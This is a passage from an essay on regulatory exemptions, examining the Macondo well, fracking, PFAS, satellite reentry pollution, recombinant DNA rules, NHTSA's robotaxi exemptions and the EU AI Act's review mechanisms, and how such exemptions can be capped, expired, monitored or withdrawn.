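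BP's exploration plan gave a worst-case spill of 162,000 barrels a day. Another MMS office compared that figure with BP's cleanup plan while the environmental reviewers were finishing their work, but nobody put it in the environmental documents. The agency also based its spill probabilities on accidents in US waters, which left out Ixtoc I, a Mexican offshore well that blew out in 1979 and leaked 10,000 to 30,000 barrels a day for nine months.

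Even the American record was limited evidence of safety. By 1995, companies had started 901 deepwater wells in the Gulf of Mexico without a major blowout (an uncontrolled escape of oil or gas). By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a rate of up to about one major blowout per 300 wells. At that rate, 3,754 wells would have had about 12 major blowouts.

On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while its crew was completing the Macondo well. Eleven people died and more than four million barrels of oil escaped, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. BP took 87 days to stop the flow.

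MMS had anticipated that a spill could last about that long. In a 2000 environmental assessment, it estimated that controlling a deepwater blowout could take 60 to 120 days, and it recommended more research on the consequences. Officials decided that none of the research was urgent enough to delay drilling decisions. Legal Planet (2010) pointed out that the later impact statements never drew on this discussion.

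An environmental assessment of BP's plan probably would not have prevented the blowout. Rusch reported for the Yale Journal on Regulation that the national commission traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, and a reviewer in 2009 could hardly have found mistakes that crews had not yet made. The reviewer would probably also have reused the old spill estimates, because the law gave MMS only 30 days to decide on the plan.

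A review might have done more to shorten the spill. BP claimed it could handle a spill of 300,000 barrels a day in a response plan that mistakenly listed walruses among the Gulf's wildlife. An official required to explain in writing how BP would stop a spill of that size might have noticed that BP had no proven way to do so.

In June 2010, after the disaster, regulators again required companies to describe blowouts and worst-case spills, a requirement that a 2008 notice had partly waived. By August they expected to write an environmental assessment for every deepwater exploration plan, and in October they began reviewing the exclusions, according to Mississippi-Alabama Sea Grant. The exclusion had by then been in place for 24 years, and BP was lobbying to expand such exemptions 11 days before the explosion, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *US Exempted BP's Gulf Drilling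 From Environmental Impact Study*.

### Hydraulic fracturing

In hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, a company pumps fluid into a well at high enough pressure to crack the rock and release oil or gas. A federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that fracking coal beds in Alabama counted as underground injection, which the Safe Drinking Water Act regulates. The EPA then studied whether fracking coal beds for methane endangered drinking water.

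The EPA concluded in 2004 that fracking in coal beds posed "little or no threat" to drinking water and that no further study was justified at the time. Its staff reviewed published research and interviewed state officials and residents but did no new fieldwork. Their main worry was diesel fuel, which some companies used in the fluid and which contains benzene, a carcinogen. Three large fracking companies had agreed in 2003 to stop injecting diesel into coal beds that contain drinking water.

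The Energy Policy Act of 2005 exempted fracking from the underground injection rules unless the fluid contains diesel. The exemption covers all oil and gas wells, although the EPA had studied fracking only in coalbed methane wells.

There was a decent argument for this extension. Coal beds are often shallow and close to drinking water, while the shale that companies now frack is usually thousands of feet below it. If fluid rarely rises from a coal bed into an aquifer, it should rise from deep shale even more rarely. But shale wells need much more fluid. According to the 2004 study, fracking a coalbed well took roughly 50,000 to 350,000 gallons. The median well fracked between 2011 and early 2013 took about 1.5 million. More fluid means more trucked chemicals, storage tanks and wastewater, so there are more ways to contaminate water from the surface.

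The EPA published a much larger assessment in December 2016, after Congress asked it to look again. The agency found that activities connected with fracking can harm drinking water in some circumstances, such as when chemicals spill, a well leaks or a company stores wastewater in an unlined pit. The damage ranged from temporary changes in water quality to contamination that made private wells unusable.

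The EPA could not estimate how often this happened. In a 2015 draft it had reported no evidence of "widespread, systemic impacts", but it dropped the phrase after its scientific advisers objected that it lacked quantitative support. The agency named several gaps in the data:

- In many places nobody had tested the groundwater before drilling began, so there was nothing to compare later samples with.
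- Records of where companies had fracked wells, and how close those wells were to drinking water, were incomplete.
- The EPA identified 1,606 chemicals in fracking fluids or wastewater but found the toxicity values it needed to assess long-term exposure for only 173.
- Companies had withheld the names of some chemicals as confidential business information.

Eleven years after the exemption, the government knew that harm occurred but had no reliable estimate of how often. A federal permit system might have supplied some of the missing records. It would have required tests for leaking wells but done less about surface spills. States had their own rules for well construction, so the exemption did not leave the industry unregulated.

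The permit system can also miss risks, as it did in Oklahoma. Before 2009 the state typically had one or two earthquakes of magnitude 3 or greater a year. In 2015 it had about 900, mostly because oil and gas companies were injecting huge volumes of wastewater deep underground. The disposal wells were never exempt and had permits under the same drinking water law, but the permit rules were designed to protect aquifers, not to prevent earthquakes.

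Congress has left fracking's 2005 exemption in place. Its defenders can point out that fracking made gas cheap enough to replace much of America's coal power, which reduced air pollution and carbon emissions. Slower permitting would have delayed some of that benefit, though nobody knows by how much.

### PFAS

PFAS are a group of thousands of synthetic chemicals with strong bonds between carbon and fluorine. Many repel water and grease, so manufacturers have used them in stain-resistant fabrics, food packaging and firefighting foam. The same bonds make them break down extremely slowly in the environment.

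The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let companies keep selling chemicals already on the market without review. The EPA's first inventory listed about 62,000 of them. A small share were PFAS, including PFOA, which DuPont used in making Teflon, and PFOS, which 3M used in stain repellents. The EPA could order a company to test an existing chemical, but it generally had to show first that the chemical might be dangerous or that exposure was substantial, which was hard to do without tests. By 2009 it had required tests for only about 200 of these chemicals.

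At 500 chemicals a year, reviewing the whole list would have taken until about 2100. Officials could still have started with chemicals that don't break down and that build up in people, since both properties are fairly cheap to check and make a mistake harder to reverse.

Much of the missing evidence on PFOA and PFOS was in the manufacturers' files. 3M found fluorinated chemicals in its workers' blood in the 1970s. In 1984 DuPont detected PFOA in tap water near its plant in West Virginia but did not tell the EPA. In 2005 DuPont agreed to a $16.5 million settlement over information it had failed to report.

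3M announced in 2000 that it would stop making PFOS, after telling the EPA that the chemical was present in the blood of the general public. Nearly all Americans tested have some PFAS, the class of chemicals that includes PFOS and PFOA, in their blood. In 2023 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified PFOA as carcinogenic to humans and PFOS as possibly carcinogenic. In 2024, 48 years after Congress let existing chemicals stay on the market, the EPA set its first enforceable national limits on both chemicals in drinking water, at 4 parts per trillion each.

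New PFAS could enter the market through a different exemption. A company that wants to make a new chemical normally submits it to the EPA for a 90-day review. Since 1995, a chemical made in quantities of up to 10,000 kilograms a year has been able to qualify for a 30-day review instead, after which the company could start production if the EPA hadn't objected. This low-volume exemption is sensible for most chemicals, because small batches usually mean small exposures and a full review could cost more than a specialty product earns.

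It is less sensible for a chemical that lasts for decades, because the amount in the environment depends on total production as well as this year's. Even one year's quota can be large compared with a strict limit. Suppose that 10,000 kilograms of a chemical as potent as PFOA all ended up in fresh water. Diluting it to 4 parts per trillion, or 4 nanograms per liter, would take

$$\frac{10^{16}\ \text{nanograms}}{4\ \text{nanograms per liter}} = 2.5 \times 10^{15}\ \text{liters},$$

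which is about five times the volume of Lake Erie. Most of a chemical normally stays in products or goes to waste treatment, and many PFAS may be less toxic than PFOA, so this is a worst case. But it shows how poorly annual weight measures the possible harm.

In 2016 the EPA persuaded companies to withdraw more than half of the 82 low-volume exemptions that then existed for long-chain PFAS, the group that includes PFOA and PFOS. In 2021 it announced that it expected to deny new exemption requests for PFAS because its 30-day review was too short to assess such complicated chemicals. A rule published in December 2024 made PFAS ineligible for the exemption. The rule also requires companies to wait for the EPA's approval before using the exemption for any other chemical, but it did not cancel existing exemptions.

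Of the four cases, PFOA is the one where review would most likely have caught the problem. Methods available in the 1970s could measure its persistence, and the manufacturers already had worrying data. But review would have worked only if the law had forced them to hand over that data. A reviewer who saw only a chemical formula and a sales estimate might well have approved PFOA.

### Satellites that burn up in the atmosphere

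The FCC based its 1986 exclusion on its experience with telecommunications in general, which had rarely raised environmental concerns. In its draft order of September 2026, the FCC reported that only 51 of 6,452 applications to register antenna structures in one six-month period needed an environmental assessment, and that no FCC action had ever needed an impact statement.

These figures are good evidence about towers, but satellites, unlike towers, can burn up in the atmosphere. The exclusion also partly explains the absence of impact statements, because the agency seldom examined an excluded project closely enough to find that it needed one.

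The number of satellites has grown greatly since 1986. When GAO questioned the exclusion in November 2022, the largest constellation, SpaceX's Starlink, had 2,146 satellites, according to E&E News' *GAO urges review of satellites’ environmental impacts*. About 15,000 satellites from all operators are active today. Scientific American's *Satellite Constellations Could Harm the Environment, New Watchdog Report Says* quotes GAO's Andrew Von Ah as saying "We think they need to revisit" the exclusion because the situation is so different from 1986.

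Operators usually dispose of satellites in low orbits by letting them fall back and burn up, which leaves metal in the stratosphere. For *Metals from spacecraft reentry in stratospheric aerosol particles* (2023), Daniel Murphy and colleagues flew a research aircraft from Alaska into the stratosphere and analyzed individual particles with a mass spectrometer. About 10% of the larger sulfuric acid particles contained aluminum and other metals from spacecraft. The metals' proportions matched spacecraft alloys, and for some elements, such as lithium and copper, more came from spacecraft than from meteors. Given the launches then planned, the researchers expected the share of affected particles to reach about half within a few decades.

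In 2026 Robin Wing and colleagues reported that a laser instrument in Germany had measured about ten times the normal amount of lithium at an altitude of 96 kilometers. They traced the lithium to a SpaceX rocket stage that had burned up about 20 hours earlier.

None of these measurements shows damage. Scientists worry mainly about aluminum oxide, which can speed up reactions that destroy ozone and can also absorb or reflect heat. José Ferreira and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a typical 250-kilogram satellite produces about 30 kilograms of aluminum oxide when it burns up, and that satellites burning up in 2022 produced about 17 metric tons. They also estimated that the particles may take up to 30 years to sink to the ozone layer. In 2025 Christopher Maloney and colleagues modeled the release of 10,000 metric tons a year and found that parts of the middle and upper atmosphere could warm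 by up to 1.5°C. The particles' size and chemistry are still uncertain, so the effect on ozone could be serious or negligible.

SpaceX's data centers would fall within the range that these models cover. If all million satellites were in orbit, each lasted five years and all of them burned up, 200,000 would do so every year. At 30 kilograms each, they would produce

$$200{,}000 \times 30\ \text{kilograms} = 6{,}000\ \text{metric tons}$$

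of aluminum oxide a year, about 350 times the 2022 estimate. Data center satellites may well weigh more than 250 kilograms, which would raise the figure. SpaceX may also build far fewer, or send some of them to higher orbits instead of letting them burn up.

The FCC's safety rules don't deal with the metal pollution from satellites burning up in the atmosphere, and they may slightly encourage it. An operator that can't certify that its satellite will burn up completely has to show that the chance of its debris injuring someone on the ground is below 1 in 10,000. The simplest way to comply is to design the satellite to burn up completely, which leaves its metal in the air.

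The FCC accepted GAO's recommendations but did not carry them out. Communications Daily reported in October 2024 that no environmental review of satellite systems was expected soon, although the agency said it planned to propose a process for periodically reviewing its exclusion. Instead, the FCC decided in September 2026 that space operations fall outside NEPA. According to Pirate Wires, opponents could still petition or sue for a review of a particular constellation under the 1986 rule, but cannot under the new one.

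In the draft order, the FCC dismissed the atmospheric objections as "a vague and attenuated specter of undefined, ambiguous potential effects". This is a harsh but not absurd description of the science, but it is less convincing as support for the FCC's legal conclusion that the effects occur entirely outside the United States. Satellites mostly burn up below 100 kilometers, a common definition of the edge of space. The resulting particles then sink through the air above every country, including the United States.

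An environmental study in 1986 would have found nothing, because there were too few satellites to matter. A study in 2018, when the FCC approved the first 4,425 Starlink satellites, could have identified a possible risk to ozone, because scientists had already studied how aluminum oxide from rocket exhaust affects it. The study couldn't have settled whether the satellites would do harm, but it might have prompted measurements before the fleet grew.

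The FCC's November 2026 approval allows SpaceX to deploy its satellites by 2040, according to Common Dreams' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval of SpaceX's 1 Million Data Center* (2026). Pultarova (2026) reports in *Pollution and collision risks* that opponents in the United States and abroad are looking for ways to overturn the approval.

### What the four cases have in common

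| | Macondo well | Fracking | PFAS | Large constellations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exemption** | Exploration plan, under a 1980s exclusion | Fracking without diesel, 2005 | Chemicals on sale in 1976; later, new ones made in small amounts | Nearly all FCC actions, 1986 |
| **Evidence** | Past spills in US waters and earlier impact statements | A literature study of coalbed methane | Existing use; low annual volume | General experience with telecommunications |
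| **Not known** | Likelihood and effects of a very large deepwater spill | Water quality before drilling; toxicity of most chemicals | Toxicity and spread, except to some manufacturers | What burning satellites do to the upper atmosphere |
| **What emerged** | 11 deaths and over four million barrels of oil | Contaminated water in some places, at an unknown rate | Widespread contamination; PFOA causes cancer | Metals in the stratosphere; harm unsettled |
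| **Time to correction** | 24 years, then a few months after the blowout | None after 21 years | 48 years to drinking water limits | None after 40 years |
| **Would review have caught it?** | Probably not the blowout, perhaps the poor response plan | Partly | Very likely, with the companies' data | The question, but not the answer |

A lack of evidence was only part of the problem. BP had described a worst-case scenario in writing, 3M and DuPont had data on their chemicals, and atmospheric scientists knew that aluminum oxide could affect ozone. Because of the exemptions, no official had to gather this information before deciding. Fracking was the exception, because much of the evidence did not exist.

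The technologies also changed while the exemptions stayed the same. Drillers moved into deeper water, frackers moved from coal to shale, and satellite operators went from single spacecraft to fleets of thousands. Each exemption's wording still covered the new activity, so nothing prompted officials to reconsider it.

### Why these cases can't show how often exemptions fail

A list of disasters leaves out the exemptions that worked. Zapatka and Landau's sample of energy reviews alone contains about 29,000 categorical exclusions, and most of them probably covered projects that did no serious harm. A defender of exemptions could instead cite cases such as recombinant DNA research, where officials relaxed early restrictions without a known disaster.

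Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The passage on blowouts in the 2000 assessment is striking now, but officials read many warnings about accidents that never happen. To judge whether they should have acted on this one, a researcher would need to know how many similar warnings were not followed by an accident.

Deepwater drilling is the only one of the four with a usable count from which to calculate a rate of harm. One catastrophe in 3,754 wells is about 0.03%, so deepwater wells were "normally" harmless, even counting Macondo. The exclusion could have met the legal standard and still cost more than it saved. BP has put its costs from the disaster at about $65 billion, or $17 million for each of the 3,754 wells. Review at $200,000 per well would have paid for itself by preventing a little over 1% of those costs. A rate based on a single event is very uncertain, but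 even if the true rate were ten times lower, review would have broken even by preventing about 12% of the expected costs.

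## Keeping an exemption open to correction

Officials took decades to correct the exemptions for deepwater wells and PFAS, and they have not corrected the ones for fracking and satellites. Collingridge (1980) explained such delays in general terms in *The social control of technology*. People can easily change a technology while it is young, but, as Collingridge wrote, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). Once the effects are plain, so much of the economy depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that many effects become evident only as people deploy a technology and scale it up.

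Fast growth makes the problem worse. Suppose a fleet of machines doubles every year and a hidden fault takes three years to appear. When the first 100 machines start to fail, the fleet has already grown to 800, and 700 of them are too new to have shown the fault.

Collingridge recommended decisions that people can reverse cheaply once they discover a mistake, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma. However, investors will pay less for a plant that a regulator might close in two years. The dilemma does not always hold. DuPont had early evidence that PFOA could be harmful, and governments eventually removed lead from gasoline, though in the United States that took until 1996.

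### Recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1982

Regulators began with strict rules for recombinant DNA work and exempted most of it as evidence came in. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In June 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack learned that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack worried that the result might cause cancer in people (Pollack and Cobb, 2022, *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*).

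In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists called for a voluntary pause on two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind gave bacteria resistance genes that their species lacked. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and sometimes pass on. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they wanted scientists to build containment into each experiment and match it to the estimated risk.

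In June 1976 NIH turned this principle into guidelines for the research it funded. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory (P1) to one with airlocks and sealed cabinets (P4). They also set three levels of biological containment, based on how poorly the host bacteria would survive outside the laboratory. A scientist needed a P3 laboratory and a specially weakened strain to put mouse DNA into *E. coli*. NIH banned six kinds of experiment, including any deliberate release into the environment.

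Nobody had yet observed the harm these rules were meant to prevent, but researchers could test the steps that would lead to it. For an accident to spread disease, the bacteria would have to survive in people or pass on their new DNA, and that DNA would have to do damage.

Laboratories had grown K-12, the usual research strain of E. coli, since the 1920s. In 1975 two British bacteriologists, E. S. Anderson and H. Williams Smith, separately reported feeding it to people, and it disappeared from their guts within about a week. Roy Curtiss at the University of Alabama then built a much weaker version that needed a nutrient scarce in the gut and was sensitive to bile. NIH required that no more than one cell in 100 million of such a strain be able to maintain the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. Curtiss's strain did not survive passage through rats. In 1980 Stuart Levy and colleagues reported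 that it lasted a few days at most in human volunteers, and they detected no transfer of its plasmid to other gut bacteria. These trials were too small to rule out rare events.

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH tested the last step. In a P4 laboratory, they put DNA from the polyoma virus into weakened *E. coli*. Polyoma infects mice so readily that a tiny dose leaves detectable antibodies. They fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. None of the mice that received bacteria with a single copy of the viral DNA became infected. Purified DNA with a single copy also failed to infect mice unless the researchers first cut the viral part free.

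Some mice did become infected when the researchers joined two copies of the viral DNA end to end and injected the purified product. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon objected in *Nature* in 1979 that this was a new route of infection and that supporters had played it down. The usual reply was that the cloned DNA was still far less infectious than the virus, which scientists already handled with ordinary precautions. That is a good answer for polyoma, but we can't generalize from one virus to every gene that someone might clone.

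### How the exemptions followed

NIH relaxed the rules in steps, some before the direct tests were finished. At a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in infection broadly agreed that inserting DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic germ, though some participants still worried that K-12 could pass the DNA to hardier bacteria. That year biologists discovered that many animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria can't remove, so an inserted animal gene would often produce nothing. In 1978 virus experts meeting in Ascot, England, recommended looser rules for viral DNA. NIH adopted their advice that December with a few changes, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

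The December revision exempted several classes of experiment. The polyoma results appeared in *Science* the following March, but NIH officials may well have known of them earlier because NIH scientists had done the work. In January 1980 NIH allowed most K-12 experiments in ordinary laboratories, and in 1981 it exempted most of them. In 1982 it replaced the remaining bans with case-by-case review but rejected a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary.

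The K-12 exemption did not cover genes for potent toxins, DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, or cultures larger than 10 liters. Unlike drillers who moved into deeper water, scientists who moved into riskier work therefore went back to review.

James Watson, who had joined Berg in calling for the pause, came to regard it as a mistake. The feared hazards did not appear, and *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* reports that by 1982 the laboratory research had proven generally safe. The rules had slowed work on cancer viruses. They had also delayed the polyoma tests, because Rowe and Martin had to wait for a P4 laboratory before they could test whether such laboratories were necessary.

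Defenders reply that the early caution made the later freedom possible. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of this research at Harvard and MIT for several months. In 1977 Congress considered several bills to regulate it but passed none, partly because NIH already had rules and evidence that it could loosen them safely. Without the rules, scientists would also have had less reason to test the risks by feeding bacteria to volunteers or virus DNA to mice.

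The 1976 rules were stricter than the hazard required, but officials could not have known that at the time. They could have done better by giving the safety tests priority for space and money from the start. Conditions were also unusually favorable for correcting the rules, because NIH paid for much of the research and so had leverage over it, a mouse infection shows up within weeks, and no large industry yet depended on the outcome. The evidence applied only to laboratories, and the Berkeley frost experiment later showed that a good record indoors was weak evidence about spraying bacteria on a field.

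### Caps on numbers

A regulator can limit the damage from a mistaken exemption by capping how many units it covers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can let a manufacturer sell or operate vehicles that don't meet federal safety standards. Most of these exemptions cover no more than 2,500 vehicles a year for up to two years, according to NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*. The cap would work the same way for an exemption from review, although NHTSA's exemptions are from design rules, and the agency reviews each application and takes public comments.

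On July 31, 2026, Amazon's subsidiary Zoox became the first company with such an exemption for paid rides in robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals. The exemption covers parts of eight standards, including those for windshield wipers, brakes and rear visibility. NHTSA (2026) granted it after finding that the car is at least as safe overall as one that complies. Zoox had previously operated under a demonstration exemption that covered only vehicles NHTSA had individually listed and banned paid rides.

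The cap leaves room to learn a good deal. American drivers averaged about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. By the rule of three, a fleet would need

$$\frac{3}{1.2 \times 10^{-8}} = 250 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than that. If 5,000 robotaxis each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover the distance in one year. The fleet of 105 vehicles that Zoox had shortly before the exemption would take almost 48 years. And if the robotaxis turned out to be ten times as deadly as ordinary drivers, the capped fleet would cause about 30 deaths a year. That would be terrible, but officials would notice it long before there were a million such cars on the road.

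Oddly, though, the cap is tied to the car's missing equipment. A car with no driver doesn't need wipers for the driver's view, so that part of the exemption is close to trivial. The software is the uncertain part, yet a company that installs similar software in an ordinary car with a steering wheel needs no exemption and faces no cap.

Even Zoox's cap may not last. NHTSA is rewriting the standards so that individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary". The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026) would stop federal standards from requiring manual controls in vehicles that only software can drive. It would instead require manufacturers to write a safety case, a structured argument that the driving system is safe. NHTSA has also started work on performance standards for these systems. Ending the cap would be reasonable if those standards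 were in place first. Otherwise, the cap and its conditions would disappear before their replacement exists.

### Expiry dates

An exemption with an expiry date ends unless someone acts, even if no one has noticed any harm. The company must also justify any renewal. This protection is weaker for NHTSA's exemptions, because a manufacturer that submits a complete renewal application at least 60 days before expiry keeps its exemption until the agency decides, so a slow decision extends the exemption. Expiry also stops only production, and vehicles already built can stay in use under the original terms for as long as they last.

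The same weakness appeared in the EU's rules on hazardous substances in electrical equipment. The EU restricted mercury but exempted fluorescent lamps, because they couldn't work without it. The exemptions for common lamps were due to expire in July 2016. Manufacturers applied for renewal, which kept the exemptions in force, and the European Commission did not decide until December 2021. It then set the exemptions for the most common types to end during 2023, mainly because LED lamps could replace them. The expiry date eventually forced a decision, but the decision came more than five years late and depended on a good substitute being available.

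An exemption can also expire before it has produced much evidence. In 2020 NHTSA let the company Nuro deploy up to 5,000 driverless delivery vehicles over two years. Nuro built only a small fleet, so the exemption ended without providing most of the experience it allowed.

### Registration and incident reports

To withdraw an exemption, officials need to know which companies are using it. Each company with a low-volume exemption for PFAS had applied to the EPA for it, so the agency had a list and was able to persuade companies to give up many of these exemptions. American food law, by contrast, lets a company decide for itself that an ingredient is "generally recognized as safe" and use it without telling the FDA. Government auditors found in 2010 that, as a result, the FDA generally had no information about such decisions. The EU's register of self-exempted AI systems avoids this problem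 for listed uses, but not for the much larger number of unlisted ones.

A register shows who is using an exemption, but regulators usually rely on incident reports to learn what happens next. Until 2021, NHTSA learned of crashes involving automated driving from the press, local police or companies that volunteered the information. Since then it has required companies to report them. From June to the end of 2025, it received reports of 517 alleged crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). Follow-up on such reports had contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls by July 2026.

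This is decent evidence that reporting leads to corrections, but the 517 crashes can't be converted into a crash rate because the reporting order doesn't require companies to report miles driven. The House text would add quarterly mileage reports. In 2025, NHTSA dropped the requirements to report some minor crashes and to file monthly reports when there was nothing to report. Its reason was sensible, since those reports seldom led to any action. But when a company sends nothing, officials can no longer tell whether it had no crashes that month or failed to report them.

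Reports also depend on the honesty of the company that writes them. In October 2023, a robotaxi from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise struck a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. California officials said Cruise had not initially told them about the dragging and that they learned of it from another government agency. They suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash. NHTSA later fined the company $1.5 million over incomplete reports. Regulators responded quickly in the end, partly because the crash was visible and more than one agency had received information about it. A biased hiring program would leave no such visible evidence.

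Zoox's exemption combines several of these tools. *Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls* (Roy, 2026) reports that Zoox must tell NHTSA about crashes and inappropriate stops, and that the agency will adjust its conditions based on how the vehicles behave. NHTSA does this through "operational authorizations", which it can change without reopening the whole exemption. The agency has reason to watch closely, because Zoox recalled the software on its entire fleet a few weeks before the approval, after one of its cars drove into a fire scene (Tolomia, 2026, *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels*).

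NHTSA may end an exemption that no longer serves the public interest and the aims of the safety law, or that the company obtained with false or misleading information. Anyone can petition the agency to end one. The standard is flexible, but it sets no crash rate at which the agency would act.

### Supervised trials

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new product for a limited time under a plan agreed with officials. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires each member country to have at least one sandbox for AI by August 2, 2027, a year later than originally planned. Officials can suspend a test if it creates a significant risk that the company can't reduce. A company that follows the plan and the officials' guidance in good faith avoids fines under the AI Act but must still pay for any harm it causes.

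Officials are therefore watching the trial and can stop it, which is more than most exemptions provide. But the evidence that sandboxes work is mostly about business. Britain's financial regulator opened an early one in 2016, and Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found in 2020 that companies entering it raised about 15% more capital over the next two years. That suggests investors valued the regulator's attention, but it doesn't show that the trials caught bad products. Officials may also grow attached to the companies they help, and one stated aim of the EU sandboxes is to speed up access to the market.

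### Scheduled review under the AI Act

Article 112 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to consider once a year whether to amend the list of high-risk uses. Article 7 lets the Commission add a use without new legislation if the use falls within one of the eight listed areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already on the list. The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk. It can't add a new area, but it must report by August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether lawmakers should add one.

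An annual duty to review is much stronger than the review every seven years that American environmental officials once recommended. The power to amend the list renews automatically every five years unless Parliament or the member states object. The 2026 amendments did not change Article 7 or Article 112.

The harder problem is getting reviewers enough evidence. The Act's duty to report serious incidents covers high-risk systems but not ordinary systems outside that tier. If an unlisted use starts to hurt people, the Commission will probably hear about it from complaints, journalists or researchers. It then has to show that the risk matches that of the listed uses, even though it has less data on the unlisted use. Studying even a small sample of unlisted systems each year would help.

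### Why withdrawal is difficult

Nobody seems to have counted how often regulators withdraw exemptions overall. NHTSA publishes a notice of each termination but apparently no total, and American agencies don't routinely track how often they use their categorical exclusions. The withdrawals described so far had varied causes, including a disaster in the Gulf, a substitute for mercury lamps and, for medical gloves, a change of administration. The glove exemption lasted only three months, which was probably too short for many companies to come to depend on it. This fits Collingridge's account.

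Once companies have invested under an exemption, they have a legal argument for keeping it as well as a political one. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency must justify a change of policy in more detail if people have seriously relied on the old one. A company can hardly claim it relied on permanent terms if the exemption had an expiry date and adjustable conditions from the start, so these are much easier to include at the beginning than to add later. Baseline data also has to be collected early, because a water sample from before drilling is cheap to take but can't be obtained afterward.

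Once an exemption shifts the burden of proof, shifting it back is harder. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that NIH's 1978 guidelines suggested that those who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. That was fair for the *E. coli* strain K-12, which scientists had studied closely. But for the chemicals that Congress left on the market in 1976, the burden fell on the EPA before most of the tests had been done.

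Regulators can avoid part of this argument by deciding in advance what result would end the exemption. Suppose NHTSA suspended a robotaxi exemption if the fleet had seven or more deaths in 250 million miles. A fleet exactly as deadly as ordinary drivers would average three deaths over that distance and would reach seven by bad luck about 3% of the time. A fleet three times as deadly would average nine and reach seven about 79% of the time. Few people would want to wait for seven deaths, and a trigger based on serious injuries would work sooner because injuries are much more common. But a company close to the limit would then have a strong reason not to report the next injury, so officials would also need to check its reports against hospital or police records.
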